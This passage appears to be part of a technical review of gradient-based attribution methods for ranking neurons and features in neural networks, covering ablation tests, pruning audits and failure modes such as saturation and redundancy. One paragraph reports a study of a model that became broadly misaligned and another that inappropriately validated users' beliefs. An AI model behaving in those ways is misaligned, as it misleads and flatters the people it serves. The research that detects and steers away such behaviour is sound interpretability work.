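Yamamoto and colleagues had to combine both positions and samples in their search for neurons that support language models' cultural knowledge. They used 12,701 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, from a dataset called BLEnD. For each question $x_q$, they took a neuron's largest signed score over token positions, with the probability $p_q$ of the correct answer as the target. They then added up these maxima, weighted by the same probability:

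$$S_j = \sum_q p_q \max_t s_{jt}(x_q)$$

The weights are meant to give more influence to questions that the model answers confidently. But if the answer is a single token, a probability score already contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so the weighted score contains $p^2(1-p)$. This factor is largest at $p = 2/3$ and goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

Some high-scoring neurons may only help with the multiple-choice format, so Yamamoto and colleagues subtracted each neuron's score on prompts without the question. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on simple reading exercises with a country's name as the answer. From the rest, they kept fewer than 1% of the model's total neurons and masked them to see what the model could no longer do.

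For Gemma 3 12B, they also repeated the selection with the mean over positions instead of the maximum. The table gives the model's accuracy on BLEnD questions from topics not used for the selection, on another cultural test (CulturalBench), and on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

| Masked neurons | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
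| None | 0 | 64.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| Random | 8,087 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Chosen by maximum | 8,087 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
| Chosen by mean | 8,151 | 59.5% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

The maximum was much better than the mean at finding neurons that the model needs for cultural questions. This is surprising, because masking removes a neuron at every position, and the sum of its scores over positions estimates the effect of removing it. The mean is that sum divided by the number of positions. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that many tokens carry no cultural information, so averaging over all tokens obscures the few that do. Errors in the linear estimate could also build up over a long prompt. The comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't establish that the maximum is better in general.

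The control prompts in this design are shorter because they lack the question, and a maximum over fewer positions tends to be smaller. Subtracting the control score may therefore leave a difference that comes partly from prompt length.

Across six models, masking the neurons chosen by maximum score reduced accuracy on BLEnD from 58–66% to 32–40%, where guessing would give 25%. The effect was not always specific to culture. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking these neurons also lowered accuracy on a test of common sense from 77% to 52%, while masking random neurons lowered it to 73%.

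The name "culture-general", which Yamamoto and colleagues give these neurons, describes their combined scores better than their scores on individual questions. Among questions where Gemma 3 12B gave the correct answer a probability above one half, the top-ranked neuron's score was positive on only 29%, and those questions covered many topics and countries. The researchers conclude that the neuron encodes particular pieces of knowledge rather than acting as a general signal that a question is about culture.

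They also combined scores within each country and kept neurons whose scores were unusually high for one country compared with the others. Masking the neurons for Mexico usually hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. Averaging over all 16 countries and regions would have hidden these differences.

### When the maximum and the sum agree

The choice between maximum and sum matters less in other settings. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts with at least ten worked examples of a task. All but one of the examples fitted two rules, and the remaining one showed which rule was right. They scored the prompt's tokens with several methods, including gradient times input, and checked whether the decisive example got one of the highest scores. Taking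 the maximum over an example's tokens led to the same overall trends as taking the sum. The examples within a prompt have similar lengths, which probably limits the difference.

The choice between sums and maxima mattered more when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With integrated gradients, the reasoning text received 43% of the total attribution when Ye and colleagues used sums, but 7.5% when they used maxima. With gradient times input, the reasoning text received 23% either way, but the method ranked the decisive example first 14.9% of the time with sums and 9.9% with maxima.

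### CODEC: keeping the scores for every image

Another approach is to keep a separate score for each image and look for patterns in the whole table of scores. Melander and colleagues do this in CODEC (short for "contribution decomposition"), which they applied to ResNet-50 using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

They measured each channel's contribution to the top logit. Their standard method was integrated gradients with ten steps, because they considered the plain product of activation and gradient prone to noisy fluctuations. The path runs from a baseline image to the actual one. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in the channel's activation since the previous step:

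$$c_j \approx \sum_{n=1}^{10} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{n}\,\big(h_j^{(n)} - h_j^{(n-1)}\big)$$

If the gradient were constant along the path, this would equal the plain score relative to the baseline. Computing the contributions for 16 layers took 4.1 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

Melander and colleagues then summed the contributions over locations, leaving one number per channel and image. They justify this by the completeness of integrated gradients. But positive and negative contributions can cancel in the sum. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the image. This tendency weakened in later layers, so cancellation within a channel is probably most severe near the input.

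The result for each layer is a table of channels by images. To find patterns in it, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's contributions from a few reusable patterns, which they call modes. A mode is a list of non-negative channel weights, and each image has a loading for each mode, most of them zero. If $\mathbf{D}$ contains the modes and $\mathbf{z}$ the loadings, the reconstruction is

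$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$$

They typically allowed three times as many modes as channels. The reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average, and the same method explained 84% for activations. This process can preserve a mode that appears only in images of one class, whereas averaging over all images would dilute it. However, they used only channels whose summed contribution was positive, so the modes leave out channels that lower the top logit overall.

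The autoencoder never saw class labels, but the loadings of contribution modes followed the classes more closely than those of activation modes, especially in the middle layers. To test whether the modes also affect the network's output, Melander and colleagues found the mode most correlated with each class. They then either removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode (ablation) or kept only those channels (preservation), and compared the accuracy for that class with the accuracy for a random other class.

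Removing 2% of the channels, chosen using two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise only black widows. Across the classes, contribution modes identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate the chosen class. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

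These tests are good evidence for using contributions instead of activations, but weaker evidence that the decomposition is necessary, because averaging contributions within each class is a simpler way to choose channels. For pandas, the best mode resembled the class average, with a correlation of 0.6.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a transformer that divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They summed over tokens as they had over locations in ResNet-50. Contribution modes again worked better than activation modes for ablation. In the deeper half of the network, removing the main channels of an activation mode from the residual stream hurt other classes more than the chosen one. But ablation worked less well overall than in ResNet-50, and the researchers suggest that summing over tokens may not suit the structure of a transformer's computation.

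## How well do the scores find neurons that matter in experiments?

A neuron's score predicts roughly how much removing the neuron would change the output. Researchers test this by removing the highest-scoring neurons, or all the others, and measuring the change in the output. Only some of these studies use the plain product of activation and gradient. Others use refinements such as integrated gradients, so their results are only indirect evidence about the plain product.

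### Recovering known neurons

Shilov and colleagues first checked the plain product against 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that Feucht and colleagues had already identified as helping the model add numbers. Many of these neurons also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had used interventions to learn which directions in the layer's output carry the answer, then selected the neurons whose output weights point in those directions.

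For each of the four kinds of question, Shilov and colleagues scored the layer's neurons on 256 prompts. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top token, took the absolute value, and averaged it over the prompts. The table shows how many of the known neurons were among the 40 with the highest averages.

| Question type | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share |
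|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, including 28 addition neurons, so 40 neurons chosen at random would include fewer than 0.1 addition neurons on average. The test is easier than a search of the whole model because it ranks only neurons in a layer already known to matter. The 11 addition neurons outside the top 40 are not necessarily errors, because Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by the direction of their output weights, not by the effect of removing each one.

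### Comparing the product with its two factors

The larger test by Shilov and colleagues, which doesn't need a list of known neurons, measures "coverage", the percentage of prompts for which a small group of neurons accounts for what some of the model's layers contribute to the prediction. To find candidate groups, they record the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer on every prompt, then group neurons that often appear together.

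They then remove neurons by setting their activations to zero, and compare the model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the new probabilities $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same. In the example network, removing neuron 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%, which gives a divergence of 1.68. Removing neuron 2 gives a divergence of 0.51, and removing neuron 3 gives 0. The neurons' absolute log-probability scores, which are 1.08, 0.81 and 0, rank them in the same order.

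A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

- Removing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the prediction depends on the group.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prompt.
- Removing all the MLP neurons except the group gives at most 0.2, so the group can do most of the layers' work.

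Without the second test, any group in a layer that contributes nothing would pass the third. The two tests also keep a few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One group that passes consists of six neurons that favour a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons plus four that are always on, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in their layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

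To compare scoring rules, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with a million prompts for each rule and tested the resulting groups on the same 852,263 prompts. All the rules use absolute values. The table gives the coverage of each rule's top 10,000 groups, ranked by how much coverage they add.

| How neurons were scored | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
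| The same, with each activation standardized against the neuron's usual values | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top token's log-probability alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
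| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The product of gradient and activation did better than either factor, and the gradient alone did much better than the activation alone. Multiplying the activation by the size of the neuron's output weights measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but this barely helped. The activation-based rules don't measure whether the neuron's output affects this particular prediction. Including a gradient mattered more than the choice of target.

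Activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made these groups by taking successful groups found with the product and swapping neurons between them within each layer, so they contain only neurons that the product had already selected. The result therefore doesn't show that activation alone is worse than choosing neurons at random. The drop from 9.94% to 2.91% after shuffling shows that it matters which neurons are grouped together.

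Coverage can be low even when the scores are accurate. A rule's picks may vary too much between prompts to form groups, or a prompt may have no successful group because the model spreads that computation over thousands of neurons. In the full search, with ten million prompts, coverage reached 10.3%. It was 8.7% when a single group had to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% for at least twelve.

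Two OpenAI researchers also compared attribution with activation, but for features instead of neurons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a language model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Their features, called latents, are directions in the model's activations that a sparse autoencoder has learned. They scored each latent with the plain first-order formula, using its average value as the baseline:

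$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation vector over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a given completion. A positive score means the latent makes the completion more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned completion's score for the same prompt.

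They selected the 100 latents with the largest differences across 35 such pairs. For comparison, they also selected the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They tested each latent by steering, which means strengthening or weakening it while the model writes. More of the latents chosen by attribution could raise or lower a model's misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in a second case, which used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% in the first case and inappropriate validation by 40% in the second.

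These results favour attribution, but the two lists differ in what they compare as well as in how they score latents. The attribution list comes from pairs of completions by one model, and the activation list comes from a comparison of two models, so some of the advantage may come from the paired completions rather than the gradient. The experiments also measure steering, which is not quite what the score estimates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that attribution estimates which latents caused a completion, whereas the gradient alone is best suited to finding latents that could steer a model towards it. They did not test the gradient alone.

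### Stable rankings can still be wrong

One quick way to check a ranking is to recompute it on different data and see how much it changes. Eswar and colleagues tested whether stable rankings are reliable by removing rows of weight matrices in language models. Each row produces one output of an attention or MLP layer, so setting its weights to zero turns off that output for every input.

They ranked the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B using 128 text samples and measured how well this ranking correlated with one from eight of those samples. They then removed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked 30% of rows, without retraining, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If a ranking is good, removing its lowest rows should do little damage and removing its highest rows should do a lot.

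| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

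Wanda is a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. It ranked rows almost the same way with eight samples as with 128, but removing the rows it ranked least important ruined the model's performance. Mean activation gave similar results. Relevance propagation had the least stable ranking of the five methods, but removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-8B.

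A ranking can be stable for reasons unrelated to importance. For example, sorting rows by index number gives the same order every time. Activation and weight sizes are largely properties of the model, so they change little between texts, while gradients depend more on what the model is predicting.

Some of the advantage of the gradient-based methods came from choosing the right layers rather than the right rows within them. Eswar and colleagues tested this with controls that removed the same number of rows from each layer but chose the rows at random. With the layer proportions from integrated gradients, the control had a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for the real ranking, so the choice of rows within layers helped a great deal. With the proportions from relevance propagation, the control had a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830 for the real ranking, so removing the rows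 that relevance propagation ranked lowest did more damage than removing random rows from the same layers.

The audit did not include the plain product of gradient and activation. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both modify the gradient in this product, so their success makes it plausible that the product would also beat activation here, but it doesn't show how much worse the product would do than those two methods.

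### Does a better gradient find better neurons?

In one comparison, averaging the gradient made almost no difference. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues tested several scores for finding unimportant neurons, which they wanted to switch off separately for each input to speed up language models. They ran the tests on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and judged the answers by their overlap in wording with reference answers. The signed product did about as well as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient, and both did better than the absolute product or the size of the activation.

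The study in which the signed product beat the absolute one had a different aim from that of Shilov and colleagues, who used absolute values. In the example network, the scores of neurons 1, 2 and 3 for the margin of A over B are 4, −3 and 0. Switching off neuron 2, which has the lowest signed score, makes A more likely, while switching off neuron 3, which has the lowest absolute score, changes no probability. Removing neurons with low signed scores strengthens the chosen output, which helps if that output is a good answer. Absolute scores are better for preserving what the network does, or for finding every neuron with a large effect.

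Song and colleagues conclude from the similar results that the first-order approximation is accurate. But two scores can lead to answers of similar quality even when they disagree on individual neurons, and the two differ greatly on other tasks.

*Matryoshka attribution* compares the methods on pairs of prompts with different answers. Its plain product is attribution patching, with the difference between the two answers' logits as the target. The test keeps the highest-scoring components as they are on the first prompt and replaces all the others with their values from the second. Faithfulness measures how much of the original logit difference survives:

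$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept components}) - m(\text{none kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none kept})}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference. Faithfulness averaged over all proportions of components kept can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference. This average gives most weight to large sets of components. Even a random order scores about 0.25, so the paper adds a second measure, compactness. Compactness is how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the other answer, averaged so that small sets count for more.

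Over 12 combinations of model and task, the plain product had an average faithfulness of only 0.46 for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). Integrated gradients reached 0.82 with five steps and 1.30 with ten, and 30 steps did no better. Another variant takes the gradient at one random point between the two prompts for each example. It reached 1.31 and, like the plain product, uses only one backward pass per example. Its random choices average out over many examples, so this result doesn't show that it would work as well for scoring a single sample.

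The gap depends on both the task and the size of the component, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Components and task | Average faithfulness: product | Average faithfulness: integrated gradients | Compactness: product | Compactness: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, verb agreement | 1.21 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
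| MLP neurons, verb agreement | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MLP neurons, addition | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

When whole components were ranked for addition, the product did no better than a random order, which scored 0.17 and 0.02. The weaker gradient methods differed from the better ones mainly in how they ranked MLP blocks, not attention heads. One likely reason is that replacing an entire block is a much larger change than replacing a single neuron, so a first-order estimate is less accurate. For neurons, the product matched integrated gradients on average faithfulness but was worse at finding small sets of neurons that preserve the answer, especially in arithmetic.

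Arora and colleagues used RelP, the variant that freezes the network's nonlinear parts, to look for small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "is" or "are". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the sets on 40 new pairs, replacing the activation of each neuron outside the set with its average. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons instead left almost none of the original logit difference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

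This is strong evidence that a score of this general form can find the right neurons, but the experiment did not include the plain gradient. An appendix tests the plain gradient on larger components. It reports the average distance from perfect faithfulness over five tasks, so lower is better. For whole components, the product of the plain gradient and the activation scored 0.45, and integrated gradients scored 0.41. For individual connections between components, the product and RelP both scored 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and a random order scored 0.74. The baseline made more difference than the gradient here, since the product's score worsened from 0.08 to 0.15 when average activations replaced those from the second prompt.

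Arora and colleagues also tested individual neurons on 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling the activation of one high-scoring neuron related to state capitals could change the model's answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of the questions. For the Dallas question, they sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups by apparent meaning. Rescaling a group changed the model's answer for all but one of them, the group related to the concept of a state.

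### Removing many neurons at once

Each neuron's score is computed in the intact network, but pruning removes many neurons at once. Song and colleagues found that switching off neurons in earlier layers of Phi-2 changed the scores in later layers, more for MLP neurons than for attention heads. Recomputing the scores after pruning each layer would account for this but takes many more passes through the model.

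They add a correction to each neuron's score, based on bounds they derive for the error caused by changes in earlier layers. With the corrected scores, they switched off up to 70% of neurons while losing less than 5% of accuracy on tasks such as answering questions and summarizing text. This reduced computing time by 35% and memory use by 40%. Ranking neurons by activation size instead caused large losses in Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on a test of physical common sense, even with fewer than 20% of neurons switched off. With the same ranking, the older OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% with more than 60% switched off, because it uses ReLU and many of its neurons are exactly zero on any given input.

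*Matryoshka attribution* estimates each component's effect and also measures it directly, by replacing one component at a time and running the model again. Ranking components by these exact effects gives an average faithfulness of about 1.15 over the 12 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.46 for the plain product, so most of the product's shortfall came from the linear estimate. Integrated gradients did better than the exact effects, with 1.30. Exact individual effects are not enough to choose the best set, because the test replaces many components at once.

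Conversely, removing any one of the six "an" neurons barely changes the prediction, but removing all six changes it drastically. A score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing a single neuron would be low for each of them.

### What agreement with ablation establishes

If removing high-scoring neurons changes an output much more than removing random neurons from the same layers, the score has found neurons that the output depends on. This conclusion applies only to the removal method the researchers used. In *Matryoshka attribution*, several gradient methods did well when the replacement values came from a second prompt, but much worse when the test set components to zero. Arora and colleagues' main result was more robust, since RelP did better than integrated gradients whether the replacement values were averages or zeros.

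Removal can also do damage by putting the network in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose a neuron always has an activation of 4, and later layers have adapted to this. Setting it to zero could disrupt the output even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Eswar and colleagues argue that their audit avoids this problem because they remove equal numbers of high-ranked and low-ranked rows and compare the damage. This comparison cancels the disruption that removing any rows would cause, but not disruption specific to certain rows, such as those with a large constant output.

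A successful test also doesn't show that the selected neurons are the only ones that could produce the result. Eswar and colleagues don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique, because different sets of rows can have the same effect. They consider a successful test sufficient for pruning, but not for claiming that the top-ranked rows are the mechanism behind a behaviour.

Ablation on one prompt shows that neurons matter there, but not what they do in general, so Shilov and colleagues needed evidence from many prompts for the "an" neurons. The full group that contains the six passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". On a separate random sample of "an" prompts, the six mattered for most uses of the word. Exceptions include "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" without them.

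## When does a score mislead about a neuron's importance?

A score can mislead about a neuron's importance by misestimating the effect of removing the neuron, or by estimating that effect correctly when removal is a poor test of what the neuron does. Besides biases and the maximum over outputs, the common causes are saturation, inactivity, redundancy, cancellation and very large activations.

Scores that are too low cause more trouble than scores that are too high. Kramár and colleagues point out that removing the top-ranked neurons one at a time soon reveals any that don't matter, but finding an important neuron near the bottom of the ranking could require testing them all. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt if each is counted separately at every token position.

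### Saturation

An output saturates when it stops responding to small changes in a neuron that it still depends on. For example, if the output is $f = \min(h, 1)$ and the neuron's activation is $h = 2$, the gradient is 0, so the score is 0. But removing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient over activations from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 below $h = 1$ and 0 above it, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 1, the true effect of removing the neuron.

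In a real network, one also has to decide whether the other neurons in the layer stay fixed while this one moves from zero to its actual activation. If they do, the result always equals the effect of removing the neuron, but each neuron needs its own series of backward passes, so removing it directly is faster. Methods that need less compute move all the neurons together.

One of these is neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. It moves the network's input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and measures how much of the change in the target passes through each neuron:

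$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula evaluates the derivatives at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. It requires the derivative of each neuron with respect to every input, which took so much computation that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) found a shortcut in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes with $\alpha$. By the chain rule, multiplying it by $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ and summing over the inputs gives the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes:

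$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_j}\Big|_n \big(h_j^{(n)} - h_j^{(n-1)}\big)$$

In practice, a neuron's conductance is computed over $N$ steps from the baseline to the input. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass and multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the last step. The conductance is the sum of these products, and CODEC uses the same sum. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the target between the baseline and the input.

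The plain product can still do well in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with conductance and two other measures on the image classifier GoogLeNet. For each measure and each of 100 photos, they took the ten filters ranked highest by that measure, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the top logit fell.

| Measure | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
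| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path, without the activation | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

The plain product's lead supports using it to estimate the effect of removing a single filter, at least for filters with high scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the lead because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, but the effect of a single removal is exactly what the plain score estimates. The lead is weak evidence about how common saturation is, because a saturated filter has a plain score near zero and is unlikely to be among the ten filters with the highest plain scores.

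Conductance did better at finding filters that distinguish classes. Classifiers using only five filters averaged 69% accuracy with filters chosen by conductance, 57% with the plain product and 47% with activation. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and the plain product narrowed to four points (88% against 84%).

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared the methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their activations on a black image, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation, and conductance took about 40 times as long. DeepLIFT had an average error of 145.7 and took about as long as the plain gradient. The researchers warn against assuming that the plain gradient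 will do as well elsewhere.

The evidence of saturation is clearer in attention. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's match score is higher by 10. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.99995. If a key from another prompt changes the difference to −10, this weight drops almost to zero, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that had large effects but low estimates. Replacing many of these greatly changed the attention weights.

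Their improved method, AtP*, makes two corrections to attribution patching, the first of which deals with saturated attention. It recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replacement key or query, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\sum_k \big(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k\big)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial A_k}$$

Here $A_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. It doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons, even those that act through attention in a later layer.

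In the backward pass, RelP replaces the slope of the SiLU function in Llama's MLP blocks with the ratio of SiLU's output to its input. SiLU reaches its minimum at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and its slope is zero. A neuron that supplies all of this input therefore gets a gradient-times-activation score of zero. The ratio there is 0.22, so RelP gives the neuron a score of −0.28, which is its contribution to SiLU's output compared with an input of zero.

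### Silent neurons

A neuron with an activation of zero always has a score of zero. This score is correct as a measure of the effect of removing the neuron, but a prediction can still depend on the neuron being inactive.

Suppose the output is $f = 3 - h$ and the neuron's activation $h$ is usually 3, so the output is usually 0. On one sample, the activation is 0 and the output rises to 3. The score is 0 × (−1) = 0, even though the output is high only because the neuron is inactive. With the usual activation as the baseline, the score is (0 − 3) × (−1) = 3.

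More sophisticated gradients don't by themselves prevent an inactive neuron from scoring zero. When Arora and colleagues had no second prompt to compare with, they used a baseline of zero. With that baseline, their formulas for both integrated gradients and RelP multiply by the activation, which is zero for an inactive neuron.

The score needs a nonzero gradient as well as a different baseline. An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so the gradient with respect to the weighted sum entering the neuron is also zero. This is a reason to take the gradient with respect to the neuron's output instead. Kramár and colleagues also use the output because the target is closer to linear in it.

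Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, show how the baseline affects one neuron, h1[13], in a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron was active on only 561 of 1,012 images of the digit 3. They measured its contributions along paths that started from a black, gray, white or average image. It had a nonzero contribution on 541 images with the gray baseline, 526 with the white and 560 with the average. Changing the baseline barely helped because the neuron has to become active somewhere along the path to contribute.

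The choice of baseline could also reverse the sign of the neuron's contribution. This happened on images where the neuron's activation was higher than on the black image but lower than on the gray one, because the activation rose along the path from black and fell along the path from gray.

These counts don't show whether the neuron's inactivity on the other images affected the output. One could test this by setting the neuron to a typical active value on those images and measuring how the output changes.

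### Redundancy

Scores can also mislead when neurons are redundant. In the function $f = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, with both activations at 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero, so both scores are zero. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, as the scores predict, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

The integrated gradients score depends on which neurons vary. If only $h_1$ rises from zero, $h_2$ alone keeps the output at 1, so $h_1$ again scores zero. If both rise together, the output increases until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

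The six neurons that favour a word beginning with a vowel after "an" are a real example of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues examined 100 prompts on which the six neurons together had passed the researchers' tests. In the six layers that contain these neurons, they removed all the other MLP neurons except four that are always on. For each of the 64 subsets of the six neurons, they then measured how far the next-token probabilities diverged from those of the intact model.

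| Neurons kept from the group of six | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Just two of the other neurons can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

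The experiment shows that removing single neurons can be misleading, but it doesn't show the score failing. Shilov and colleagues used their scores to find these neurons, so the scores can't all have been zero. A likely explanation is that a log-probability flattens gradually instead of stopping at a sharp limit, so some gradient remains. That gradient can be small and still give a neuron one of the five highest scores in its layer, which is all the search required.

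Not every group is redundant. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The direct way to find redundancy is to remove neurons in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Six neurons have 64 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Shilov and colleagues narrow the search by testing only neurons that often score highly together.

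### Cancellation

One neuron can affect an output through several routes with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes

$$d = a + b - ab$$

Suppose neuron $a$ raises the output directly and lowers it through a hidden neuron $c$, which computes the product $ab$. If $b = 1$, the two effects cancel exactly. The score of $a$ is then zero, and removing $a$ indeed leaves the output unchanged, even though both routes are active.

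With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 1, and removing $a$ raises it to 2. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = -1$, so the plain score of −1 is exactly right. But integrated gradients gives zero when $a$ and $b$ rise together from zero, because the gradient falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages to zero. RelP also gives zero because it halves the gradient through the product, which makes the total gradient $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 0$.

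Liu and colleagues address this by scoring each route separately. They multiply the gradients along one route, rather than summing over all routes as the chain rule does, and average the product over the path from the baseline. In the example, the direct route from $a$ contributes 1 and the route through $c$ contributes −1, so the two cancel and the sum is zero.

The neuron h1[13] is in the first hidden layer of a classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. On images of the digit 3, it was often active but contributed little to the logit for 3. It has 16,384 routes to that logit through the next two layers, and the positive and negative contributions along them were both large but almost cancelled. Their sizes were similar to those for the logits for 8 and 9, where the neuron's net contribution was large.

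Liu and colleagues call this neuron "silent", although its activation isn't zero. When they replaced the signals along all of its routes with those from a black image, the change in each logit closely matched the neuron's net contribution. A near-zero contribution was therefore a good guide to the effect of removing the neuron, but it didn't mean the neuron was doing nothing.

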